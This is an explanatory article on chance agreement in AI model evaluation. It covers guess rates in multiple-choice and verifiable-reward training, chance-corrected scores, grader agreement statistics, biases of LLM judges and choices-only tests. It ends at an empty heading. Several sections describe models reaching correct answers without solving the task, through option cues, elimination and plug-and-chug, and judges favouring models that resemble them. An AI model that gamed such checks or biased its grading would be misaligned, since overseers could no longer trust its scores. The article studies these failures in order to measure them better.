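# Guessing and chance agreement in multiple-choice and short-answer checks of AI models

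## What does a correct answer prove when it could have been guessed?

Many tests of AI models, and many of the rewards in their training, depend only on the final answer. A program compares the model's answer, which may be a letter, a yes or no, or a number, with a stored correct answer called the reference answer. The answer space is the set of answers the check can receive. It contains two answers for a yes/no question, four for the usual multiple-choice question, and a thousand for an integer from 0 to 999. The program rarely makes a mistake in the comparison, but it is less certain what a match shows about the model, because a model that failed to solve the task still has to answer, and its answer will often be right by chance if the answer space is small.

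One counting problem asks how many of the integers from 1 to 1000 are divisible by 3 or by 7. There are 333 multiples of 3, 142 multiples of 7, and 47 multiples of both, so the answer is 333 + 142 − 47 = 428. An examiner can ask for this answer in at least four ways.

The yes/no version might be "Is the number greater than 400?" A model that forgot about the double counting and got 475 would answer yes and pass, because the check receives only that one word. A random guess would pass half the time.

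The multiple-choice version offers 428, 475, 381 and 47. Each incorrect option (a distractor) is the result of a specific mistake. A model gets 475 if it doesn't subtract the overlap, 381 if it subtracts it twice, and 47 if it counts only the overlap. This version therefore detects a model that forgets the overlap, but not one that makes a rough estimate. A third plus a seventh minus a twenty-first of 1000 is about 429, and 428 is the closest option.

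If the model must supply an integer from 0 to 999, the estimate of 429 fails, and a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct.

Finally, the examiner can accept a free-form answer, which the model writes without being shown any options. (The integer version is also free-form, strictly speaking, but it limits the possible answers.) The check may receive "428", "four hundred and twenty-eight", "333 + 142 − 47" or a whole paragraph. Guessing almost never works here, but the program has to decide whether the response means the same as the reference answer, and programs get this wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of such errors, gives the example of a string comparison that rejects 0.5 because the reference reads 1/2.

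In all four versions the model's working stays outside the comparison.

### Why answer spaces stay small

Multiple choice is attractive because grading it is fast, objective and easy to automate, as Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. A question in ordinary language can have many correct answers, since every paraphrase counts, and grading a free response means deciding whether it is one of them. A list of options leaves only one correct answer. But it also changes the task, because the model only has to tell the correct answer apart from a few incorrect ones instead of producing it. Chandak and colleagues show an item on which DeepSeek v3 picks the right option but answers the same question wrongly when the options are removed.

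Benchmark builders have mostly accepted the risk of lucky guesses and used multiple-choice questions. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) trace the format in machine reading back to a 2013 test of 660 children's stories with four-option questions. Later examples include MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. By their count, multiple choice supplied three of the four datasets in OpenAI's 2024 post on its o1-preview model and 66% of the tasks in Meta's announcement of Llama 3.1. In a collection of real user conversations, such questions made up 7.2% of the tasks.

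Training uses the same kind of check. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, a scorer rates them, and an update makes attempts like the better-rated ones more likely. For chat assistants, the scorer was typically a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant, replaced that network with a simple program that verifies answers and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

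The loop is short. The model writes several responses to one question, reasoning included; each such sample is a rollout. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout, compares it with the reference answer, and pays 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. In the common version, the update then favours the rollouts that scored above the average of their group. (Code has its own variant, in which the program runs tests instead of comparing answers.)

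The Chinese developer DeepSeek made the approach famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It sampled 16 responses per question and rewarded them only for formatting and a correct final answer. Over the training of its R1-Zero model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are integers from 0 to 999, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Blind guessing can't explain that rise when there are a thousand possible answers. But the argument is much weaker for the roughly 22,000 multiple-choice science questions that were also in DeepSeek's training data, where the reward was for naming the matching option.

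Other developers also use rewards of this kind. *WildSci* (2026) builds multiple-choice questions from scientific papers and rewards the matching option, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) uses fixed rules to reward true/false, multiple-choice and numerical answers. *StructVRM* (2025) gives the usual case for such rewards, which is that they require little computation, are deterministic and are free of noise. That is a fair description of comparing two letters, but not of what the letter reveals about the reasoning before it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), a paper on the method, defines separate quantities for whether the chain of reasoning is correct and whether the final answer is correct. The reward equals only the final-answer quantity.

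### Five routes to an unearned answer

The guess rate, g, is the probability that a model gives the correct answer when it has not solved the task. If the model has no information about which of k options is correct, g is 1/k. In practice g is often higher, and there are at least five ways to reach a correct answer without solving the task.

A model that guesses blindly will still get some answers right, and that success rate is the baseline for judging its score. In *Big-Math*, a collection of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) put the usual chance of a correct guess at 25 to 50%. They thought this bad enough for training that they filtered out all multiple-choice, true/false and yes/no questions, although the multiple-choice filter alone matched more than 117,000 problems.

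A model that favours a particular position or label is guessing less randomly, but it does not necessarily score higher. A model that always answers C scores 25% on a four-option test whose correct answers are spread evenly across the four letters, the same as random guessing would average. If C is correct 40% of the time, the model scores 40%. It gets any one question right either every time or never, so repeating the question unchanged does not reveal that a correct answer was luck. *WildSci* reshuffles the options on every pass through the training data so that models can't memorise positions.

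Elimination needs some knowledge, but perhaps not the knowledge that the question is about. In the counting problem, anyone who notices that the multiples of 3 alone number 333 can rule out 47. Anyone who also sees that 475 counts some numbers twice is left with two options, so g is 0.5. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much elimination raises scores. They took groups of five questions about the same long passage, pooled each group's twenty options into one list, and asked models to assign an answer to each question. A model that recognises the right answer should lose no accuracy, but one that relied on eliminating a single question's weak distractors now faces the plausible answers to four others. The strongest of the eleven models lost 0.03 in accuracy, and the weakest lost 0.24. The longer prompt doesn't seem to be the cause,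 since no model fell below its ordinary multiple-choice score when the researchers filled the list with answers to unrelated questions instead.

The options themselves can also contain cues to the answer. In the earlier set of 428, 475, 381 and 47, the number 428 lies exactly midway between 475 and 381, 47 away from each. An examiner who creates each wrong option by applying one mistake to the correct answer tends to leave the correct answer in the middle, and a model can learn that pattern without doing any arithmetic about divisibility. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose among the options with the question hidden, and found cues of some kind in several popular benchmarks.

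The last route is to test each option against the question. Suppose the task is to find the whole number x for which x³ − 4x = 105, and the options are 3, 4, 5 and 6. Substituting them gives 15, 48, 105 and 192, which identifies 5 as the answer without solving the equation. Raman and colleagues call this "plug-and-chug". A looser form is to work out an approximate answer and take the nearest option, as with the 429 above.

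Some of these routes take much more ability than others. Substituting candidate answers into a cubic is real mathematics, but it isn't the ability the question was meant to test, and it is useless to someone who has the equation but no list of candidates.

### The solve-or-guess model

A simple model turns the guess rate into a statement about scores. Let a model solve a share s of the items and guess on the rest. Then

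accuracy = s + (1 − s)g,

and the share of its correct answers that rest on a solution is

s / (s + (1 − s)g).

Out of 100 four-option questions, a model with s = 0.4 solves 40 and guesses on the other 60. With g = 0.25, 15 of those guesses are correct. The model scores 55%, and 40 of its 55 correct answers, about 73%, come from solving the question. The table shows the same calculation for other answer spaces, assuming blind guessing, for this model and for a weaker one that solves 10% of the questions.

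| Answer space | g | Accuracy, s = 0.4 | Earned share, s = 0.4 | Accuracy, s = 0.1 | Earned share, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0.5 | 70% | 57% | 55% | 18% |
| Four options | 0.25 | 55% | 73% | 32.5% | 31% |
| Ten options | 0.1 | 46% | 87% | 19% | 53% |
| Integer from 0 to 999 | 0.001 | 40.1% | over 99% | 10.1% | 99% |

A correct answer multiplies the odds that the model solved the item by 1/g, where g is the chance of guessing correctly. If the model solves 40% of items (s = 0.4), the odds start at 2 to 3. The right letter out of four multiplies them by 4, which makes 8 to 3, or 73%. A correct yes or no only doubles them. The result also depends on the starting odds. For a model that solves one question in ten, more than two thirds of the correct letters on a four-option test are lucky guesses. This is a particular problem for RLVR, because a model has most to learn from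 the questions it seldom solves.

Testers can also use the solve-or-guess formula to predict a score from s, while the correction formulas for chance work back from a score to s. Raman and colleagues multiplied each model's free-form score by 0.75 and added 0.25, which is the solve-or-guess formula with g at one quarter. This gives the score to expect if the options helped only by allowing a blind guess. Nearly every model beat that score when it could reason with the options in view, and the larger models gained 30 to 40 points over their free-form scores. Suppose a model scores 40% in free form and 70% with four options. The formula predicts 55% with blind guessing, and a score of 70% requires a guess rate of 0.5, twice the blind-guessing rate. Some of the gap in the actual results may come from correct free-form answers that the grading program failed to recognise, so 0.5 would be a high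 estimate for such a model.

The formula assumes that a solved item is always marked correct, but a slip in the last line or an overly strict string comparison can cause it to be marked wrong. It also uses a single g, although each question has its own. This is harmless for the accuracy formula if g is the average over the unsolved items. Most importantly, the formula assumes that a model either solves an item or guesses, with nothing in between.

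The model that knows about the overlap in the counting problem but can't compute it has part of the solution, which puts it between solving and guessing. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of scoring rules borrowed from education research, objects that ordinary accuracy cannot distinguish a lucky guess from understanding and gives no credit for partial knowledge. That is true of a single item, but over many items partial knowledge does raise the score. A model that can always rule out two wrong options out of four will average 50% on questions it cannot solve. The solve-or-guess model counts all of this as part of the guess rate, g. The guess rate therefore describes a particular model on particular questions, and the format sets only its floor, 1/k. A more capable model can easily have a higher g than a weak one on the same test.

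It is also not always clear what counts as guessing. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models that received the options without the question. The models sometimes relied on shallow cues, but at other times they recalled relevant facts, spotted false statements among the options, or reconstructed the missing question and answered it, which is arguably harder than the original task.

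Whether a right letter after flawed steps counts as an error depends on what the check is for. For rewards, Gupta and Joshi point out that it is a success if the designer wants correct final answers and a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning. Some partial knowledge in a benchmark's average can be acceptable. It is a bigger problem in RLVR, because each reward applies to a single rollout. A response that rules out two options correctly, gets the calculation wrong and picks the right letter receives the full reward of 1, and the update reinforces the wrong calculation along with the rest.

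## How are scores and agreement rates corrected for chance?

A tester who has a score usually wants to work back from it to s, the share of items that the model solved. Rearranging the solve-or-guess formula gives

s = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g).

The top of the fraction is how far the score beats guessing, and the bottom is how far a perfect score would beat it. A model that only guesses gets 0, a perfect model gets 1, and a model that does worse than guessing gets a negative number. Statisticians measure the agreement between two graders with a fraction of the same form,

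(observed − chance) / (1 − chance),

where "observed" is the share of responses on which the graders give the same verdict.

In *Multi-Label Agreement*, a paper on comparing annotators, Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out that the chance term is never observed directly and always comes from a model of how people would assign labels without the agreement of interest. Correcting test scores also requires a model, which usually assumes that a test-taker who doesn't know the answer picks an option at random. The arithmetic is easy, and nearly all the problems with the correction come from that assumption.

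### Right minus a fraction of the wrong

School testing has its own version of the formula. Let a test-taker get R items right and W wrong, with k options per item. If it guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know, it will on average pick k − 1 wrong options for every right one that it hits by luck. W wrong answers therefore suggest W/(k − 1) lucky ones, and the corrected score takes those away:

corrected score = R − W/(k − 1).

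A model that gets 70 of 100 four-option items right has 30 wrong answers. Random guessing among four options yields about one right answer for every three wrong ones, so the 30 wrong answers imply 10 lucky guesses, which leaves 60. The formula (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 gives the same result, 0.60.

Formula scoring is traditionally called the correction for guessing. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, calls that name a severe misnomer because the corrected score doesn't estimate what the test-taker would have scored without guessing. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, calls the know-or-guess assumption behind the formula "usually totally implausible" but defends the formula under a different assumption.

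The correction formula fails when a test-taker has partial knowledge. In one of Frary's examples, a student knows none of the answers to 15 four-option items but can rule out one option on each. The student should get 5 right and 10 wrong by guessing among the remaining options, and the formula awards 1⅔ points. A model that can always rule out two of the four options averages 50%, which the formula corrects to 33%, even though the model has solved none of the items. A model that solves a third of the items and guesses blindly on the rest also averages 50%, so no calculation based on the total score can distinguish the two.

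The formula can also overcorrect. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) shows that a test-taker with false beliefs always has a lower expected score than one who knows nothing. Suppose a model solves 40% of the items and chooses an attractive distractor on all the others, such as 475 in the counting problem, which results from ignoring the overlap. None of its correct answers are lucky guesses, but the correction cuts its score from 40% to 20%.

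For current models, the correction probably leaves scores too high more often than too low. The model that scored 40% in free form and 70% with four options gets a corrected score of 60%, still 20 points above its free-form score. Frary warned against treating a corrected score as a measure of what a test-taker could do without the options, and noted that only an experiment can establish how a multiple-choice score relates to a written one.

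For ranking models the correction is usually irrelevant. If every model answers every item, and all items have the same k, the corrected score is a straight-line function of the raw one. With four options it stretches a 6-point lead to 8 points and leaves the order alone. (Test-takers who may leave items blank complicate this, as do penalties announced before the test.)

Correcting for chance can change how models rank when a benchmark mixes formats. Suppose half the items are yes/no and half have ten options. One model scores 80% on the yes/no half and 60% on the ten-option half, and another scores 90% and 48%. The first leads on raw accuracy, 70% to 69%. After correction the second leads, 61% to 58%, because each raw percentage point adds 2 corrected points on the yes/no items but only 1.1 on the ten-option items. The correction is most useful for putting different formats on one scale.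 *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses it this way to compare how often models agree with their own earlier answers across several kinds of test, some binary and some multiple-choice. A raw agreement rate of 60% would be close to chance on the binary tests but well above it on a test with many options.

### The price in sample size

Guessing adds noise as well as points, and a tester has to buy the lost precision back with more items. On a test of n items, the standard error of the accuracy A is √(A(1 − A)/n). The correction divides by 1 − g, which enlarges the error by the same factor. The variance of the estimate of s is therefore

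A(1 − A) / (n(1 − g)²).

A wrong answer requires the model to fail to solve the item and then to miss with its guess, so 1 − A = (1 − s)(1 − g), and the variance becomes A(1 − s) / (n(1 − g)). If the answers are unguessable, g is 0, A equals s, and the variance is just s(1 − s)/n. Dividing the guessable case by the unguessable one gives the number of guessable items that do the work of one unguessable item:

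A / (s(1 − g)).

| Answer space | Items needed, s = 0.4 | Items needed, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 3.5 | 11 |
| Four options | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Ten options | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Integer from 0 to 999 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If a model can solve 40% of items without guessing (s = 0.4), a test of 100 unguessable items estimates s with a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. With 100 yes/no items the standard error is 9.2 points, and it takes 350 of them to reduce it to 4.9. The raw yes/no score has a standard error of only 4.6 points, which understates the uncertainty in s because correcting for guessing doubles it. The loss of precision is greatest on hard tests. For a model that can solve only 10% of items, a yes/no test needs eleven times as many items as an unguessable one to be equally precise.

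The calculation assumes that the grader for free-form items makes no mistakes, which favors those items. Its more important assumption is that the tester knows g. If the tester's value of g is wrong, as it was when 70% became 60%, adding more items won't correct the estimate.

### A guessing floor for each question

Item response theory, a branch of statistics that many large exams rely on, lets every question have its own floor. Its three-parameter model gives the probability that a test-taker of ability θ answers a question correctly as

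P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates weak test-takers from strong ones, and c is the lower asymptote, the value that P approaches as ability falls. This is the solve-or-guess model with a smooth curve in place of s and c in place of g. On a question with c = 0.25, a test-taker whose ability exactly matches the difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% if c were 0.

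The analyst estimates c from the answers instead of setting it to 1/k. The estimate is below 1/k for a question whose distractors attract people who know a little, and above 1/k for a question that contains clues to its answer. But the estimate depends mostly on answers from weak test-takers, and a benchmark that only strong models have taken may have few of those. Each question also has a single c, whereas the guess rate as defined here varies from model to model. When a capable model eliminates two options, its probability of success rises along the curve, and the analyst counts that as ability. This is defensible for ranking test-takers, but it doesn't recover the share of questions that a model could answer with the options removed.

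### The best of many guessers

Model scores vary a good deal with the wording of the prompt and the choice of worked examples, so researchers often try many prompts and report the best result. A blind guesser scores 1/k on average in a single attempt, but its best score will beat 1/k if it gets enough attempts.

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose a fairer comparison between the best of t prompts and the best of t random guessers. The number of items a guesser gets right out of n follows a binomial distribution. If F(m) is the probability that one guesser gets at most m right, then F(m)^t is the probability that none of the t guessers gets more than m right, and the expected maximum can be calculated from these probabilities.

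On 100 yes/no questions, a coin-flipper has about a 3% chance of scoring 60 or more. The chance that at least one of ten coin-flippers does so is about 25%, and with 200 it is nearly certain. The best score among ten coin-flippers averages 57.5%, so a prompt that scores 60% after a search over ten is 2.5 points above chance rather than 10. Using more questions reduces this effect. On a 1,000-question test, it would take more than 10,000 tries for the best score from guessing to average 57.5%.

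Yauney and Mimno then checked how often this changes a conclusion. They ran six small language models on 16 tasks, with one, two or four worked examples in the prompt, and tried up to 200 sets of examples each time. The best prompt beat the usual baseline in 255 of the 288 experiments. In 56 of those 255, or 22%, it failed to beat the best of the same number of random guessers as there were prompts. All 56 failures came from eight of the tasks, with formal fallacies and language identification the worst.

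The stronger baseline is probably a little too strict because it treats the guessers as independent. Different prompts to one model tend to produce overlapping answers, so t prompts amount to fewer than t independent attempts. The stronger baseline also applies only to the questions used for the search. If a prompt is then tested once on a new set of questions, the ordinary baseline of 1/k applies.

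### Agreement between two graders

Testers usually check an automatic grader of free-form answers by comparing its marks with a person's. Raw agreement, like raw accuracy, is misleading because some of it happens by chance. If the person and the grader both mark most answers correct, they will often agree even when their marks don't depend on what the answers say.

Say that one grader marks a share p₁ of the responses correct and the other marks p₂. Cohen's kappa takes chance agreement to be the rate at which they would agree if each kept its own share but handed out marks independently:

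p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Scott's pi replaces both shares with their average, p, which gives

p² + (1 − p)².

The chance-agreement term is larger for pi than for kappa by (p₁ − p₂)²/2, so pi is never higher than kappa, and the two are equal when both graders mark the same share of responses correct. When the shares differ, the gap between pi and kappa can be large. Suppose a person marks half of the responses correct and a lenient program marks 90% correct. They can agree on at most 60% of the responses. At that maximum, kappa is (0.60 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.20, while pi is (0.60 − 0.58)/0.42, or about 0.05.

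Scott's pi is better than Cohen's kappa for checking a grading program. A lenient program inflates every score it produces, and kappa penalizes this leniency less than pi does because it calculates chance agreement from each grader's own rate of marking answers correct. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) switched from kappa to pi between versions of *Judging the Judges*, citing theoretical problems with kappa, and Chandak and colleagues followed them.

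### The dispute over skewed marks

The best-known difficulty with either choice is that the same agreement rate can give different kappas, depending on how many responses are marked correct. Two graders who each mark 90% of responses correct would agree on 82% of responses by chance, with 81% marked correct by both and 1% marked incorrect by both. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each grader's marks are split evenly between correct and incorrect, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 90% gives a kappa of 0.80.

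Critics call this a paradox because kappa can fall even when the graders' accuracy and rate of agreement stay the same. If two graders each judge 95% of correct responses and 95% of incorrect responses accurately, and their errors are independent, they agree on 90.5% of responses regardless of how many are correct. But their kappa is 0.81 if half the responses are correct, 0.61 if 90% are, and 0.14 if 99% are. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa for evaluators of fixed skill and finds that the effect becomes evident once one label makes up more than about 60% of the cases.

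The most popular alternative is AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet introduced in the early 2000s. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some cases and guess at random on the others, and he treats an even split of labels as a sign of guessing. The chance term is then 2p(1 − p), which is small when most marks are the same. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses that Gwet co-authored, reports a case where kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757 on the same data. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* quotes a widely used verbal scale on which the first value counts as "moderate" agreement and the second as "substantial". The scale's creators admitted that it was arbitrary.

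Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2p(1 − p), which AC1 uses as its estimate of chance agreement, is the probability that two independent raters disagree. AC1 therefore rises as marks become more skewed, even though skew makes agreement by luck more likely. If two raters each say "positive" 90% of the time, the lowest agreement they can reach is 80%. At that minimum, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke regard the advice to switch from kappa to AC1 while keeping kappa's verbal labels as a way of whitewashing poor rating tools.

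The next table applies the formulas to agreement between a person and a grading program. It includes PABAK, a simpler alternative that sets chance agreement at 0.5 when there are two labels.

| Situation | Raw agreement | Kappa | Pi | AC1 | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mark 50% correct | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both mark 90% correct | 90% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Both mark 90% correct, at random | 82% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
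| Person marks 90% correct, program marks everything correct | 90% | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

In the bottom row, a program that prints "correct" without reading the response gets an AC1 of 0.89, so it seems AC1 can't be the main evidence that a grader works.

Kappa's low value in the second row also reflects real disagreement about which responses are incorrect. Of 100 responses, the two graders both mark 85 correct and 5 incorrect, and they split on the other 10. The program marked incorrect only five of the ten responses that the person did. The drop to 0.14 in the 99% case reflects a real problem with the data. When the person errs 5% of the time and only 1% of responses are incorrect, about five in six of the person's "incorrect" marks are mistakes, so comparing a program's marks with the person's can't show how well the program grades.

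Some researchers avoid kappa on skewed sets. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of language models as graders, omits it because the validation sets are deliberately skewed, and reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, but they advise treating the coefficients as answers to different questions. They recommend choosing one before seeing the results and publishing it with the raw agreement, the share of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. For two graders and two labels, publishing the count for each of the four label combinations would be enough, since readers can compute every coefficient from those counts.

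Another option is to treat the person's marks as the truth. Sensitivity is the share of correct responses that the program marks correct, and specificity is the share of incorrect responses that it marks incorrect. Youden's J is their sum minus 1. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue for J when the grader is used to compare models. They prefer to report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. J equals (balanced accuracy − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), which has the same form as the earlier fraction.

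J has a direct meaning for scores. If a model truly answers a share s of the questions correctly, the program will report a score of

(1 − specificity) + J × s.

The first term acts like a guess rate because it adds credit for wrong answers. If the grading program has the same error rates on every model, this term cancels when two models are compared, and a true gap of 10 points is measured as J × 10 points. The program that marks everything correct has a J of 0, so the measured gap is 0 whatever the true gap is.

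### Checking LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that marks a response as correct or incorrect without seeing a reference answer. Researchers check these judges by comparing their marks with human marks, as they do for models that see the reference answer.

Thakur and colleagues tested graders on an easy task. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and eleven language models and two string-matching rules marked the answers using reference answers. Human graders agreed with their own majority verdict 98.5% of the time, with a Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.96. Most of the automatic graders had high raw agreement with people, but their pi values varied more widely. Llama-3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of answers, but its pi was 0.59. Gemma 2B, the smallest model, had higher raw agreement than exact string matching but the lowest pi of all the graders.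 Graders with a pi above 0.80 gave scores within 5 points of the human scores, while some with more than 90% raw agreement were off by over 10 points on a particular model.

A grader with a low pi could still be useful. A rule that accepts any response containing the reference answer had a pi of only 0.64, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did. This is expected from the formula for J when a grader's error rates are about the same for every model.

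*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared raw agreement and kappa on three benchmarks for 21 judges, which chose the better of two responses instead of marking a single one. On RewardBench, where one of the two responses is the right choice, raw agreement exceeded kappa by an average of 10 percentage points, and chance correction explains nearly all of this gap. For example, one judge had 93.7% agreement and a kappa of about 0.87, as expected if chance agreement is one half.

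The headline gap between raw agreement and kappa is 34 to 41 points on MT-Bench, where people could also declare a tie. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement too, but their numbers don't support that. With three equally common labels, 85% agreement corrects to 0.78, and they report about 0.48. Their raw figure leaves out every item that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap probably comes from judges handling ties badly. Their advice to validate a judge on more than one benchmark doesn't depend on the cause of the gap. It is well supported by the results for Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench and second from last on JudgeBench.

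A kappa also needs a point of comparison. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, finds a median kappa of 0.78 between judges and human experts across ten studies, but the labels may have been more skewed in some studies than in others, and skew affects kappa. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a better comparison. It measures how well people agree with each other, a kappa of 0.801, and tests whether a model reaches that level on the same responses, so the label mix is the same for both kappas.

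### Do models make the same mistakes?

If a judge makes the same error for every model, the error cancels when the models are compared, but a judge's error may differ between models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges favour models similar to themselves, and they needed a measure of similarity that accounted for chance agreement.

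Their starting point was an existing measure called error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa applied to two models' right and wrong answers. It removes the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Its weakness is that two models count as agreeing when both are wrong, even if they chose different wrong options. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, counts agreement only when the models choose the same option. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.) For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on items with k options, the chance term is

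a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

Dividing by k − 1 spreads wrong answers evenly over the distractors. Cohen's method, which counts how often each model uses each label, would make no sense here because a tester can shuffle the options and "B" has no fixed meaning.

Suppose two models each score 60% on four-option items. Both are right on 50% of the items, each is right alone on 10%, and both are wrong on the remaining 30%, choosing the same wrong option half of the time. Error consistency counts any two wrong answers as agreement, so the models agree on 80% of the items, against 52% expected by chance, which gives 0.58. CAPA counts wrong answers as agreement only if they match, so agreement is 65%, against 41% expected by chance, which gives 0.40.

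With this measure, Goel and colleagues compared nine judges with 39 models on 8,707 questions. The models answered each question twice, once with options, to measure resemblance, and once in free form, for the judges to mark. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but were still significant for every judge. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. This kind of bias can reverse a ranking, and a single kappa for the judge would not show it.

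Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared models of similar accuracy from different developers. CAPA was higher among the more accurate models. If that is right, having a second strong model check the first gives less protection than it appears to.

How worrying this is depends again on the chance term. In CAPA, it is the agreement expected if two models failed on unrelated questions and then picked evenly among the distractors. Real models could agree more often than that without sharing any flaw, because some questions are hard for everyone and some distractors are tempting for everyone. Better models may also rule out the implausible options and err only towards the plausible one, which would raise their agreement as they improve. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, but the effect of tempting distractors is harder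 to dismiss.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) removes the effect of shared difficulty by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. On one large leaderboard, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on 42% of these questions, against 12.7% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often. But the 12.7% baseline does not account for some wrong options being more attractive than others.

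Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, drop that assumption. They ran 38 models five times each on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question match, so a distractor that many models choose raises the baseline. The remaining excess is much smaller. On the same 0-to-1 scale, it averaged 0.17 for the 20% of pairs whose free-form writing was most alike in structure and 0.09 for the 20% that differed most. Both averages still include the effect of shared difficulty, because the baseline assumes that the two models fail independently of each other. The difference between the two groups is better evidence of common flaws than the size of either average, because both groups answered the same questions with the same distractors.

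## Can models choose the right option without seeing the question?

The choices-only test shows a model the options without the question and asks it to pick one by letter. If the options contained no information about which is correct, accuracy on questions with k options would stay near 1/k however much the model knew. Accuracy above 1/k shows that something other than the question points to the answer, such as a correct option of 428 that lies midway between two others, 475 and 381. The test doesn't show what the cue is, or whether the model would use it when it can see the question.

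Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave this test to four language models, the largest of which was LLaMA-2 70B. They used MMLU, the school science questions of ARC, and HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most sensible continuation of a short description. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model clearly beat the majority baseline, which is the score for always giving the most common letter. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 scored 58.5% without the question, 33 points above the baseline.

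### Memory, patterns or a reconstructed question

One possible explanation is that the models had met the items in training and remembered the letters. To check this, Balepur and colleagues kept the question but put the correct answer in all four slots, left the slots empty, or removed them. Only a remembered letter could help with such prompts, and the models barely beat the majority baseline even once. (A model that had learned the items with the options in a different order would escape this check.)

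Another explanation is that the models picked up patterns in the options. Balepur and colleagues showed the models each option alone and asked whether it was true. If a model accepted m options including the correct one, they gave it 1/m of a point, as if it had guessed among the m. On ARC and MMLU this score was lower than the ordinary choices-only score, so the models must have benefited from comparing the options, perhaps by looking for the odd one out. On HellaSwag two of the three models in this comparison did better when they judged the options one at a time, which suggests that the wording of single options contained cues.

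The models could also have worked out the missing question. When Balepur and colleagues asked them to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it, they were about as accurate as when they answered directly. The researchers examined 43 of LLaMA's correct answers on ARC where the invented question had an answer among the options. In 18 of these (42%), the invented question meant the same as the original. LLaMA can therefore sometimes reconstruct the question, but the sample is too small to estimate how often.

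The main reason not to treat all choices-only success as cheating is that a model may reconstruct the question from the options. Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink container, a shallow trick. It might also reason that the other three are hard to recycle, guess that the question is about recycling, and answer it with knowledge it was meant to have.

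*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used this distinction to audit 12 benchmarks. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered up to 1,000 items from each benchmark without seeing the question, and also guessed what the question was. A language model then compared each guess with the original. The audit counts an item as having a shortcut only if the models answer correctly but guess the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, this rule cut the share of items counted as having a shortcut from 83% to 6%. Under the same rule, the share was 12% on MMLU and 31% on HellaSwag.

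The 6% is probably too low. A model can guess the topic correctly and still use a shallow shortcut to choose its answer, especially on TruthfulQA, where most options are full sentences that name their subject. The same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, so some of the "guessed" questions may have come from memory. The comparison is also imperfect, since the model that made it agreed with human labels 82% of the time (kappa 0.61).

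### Training a classifier on the options

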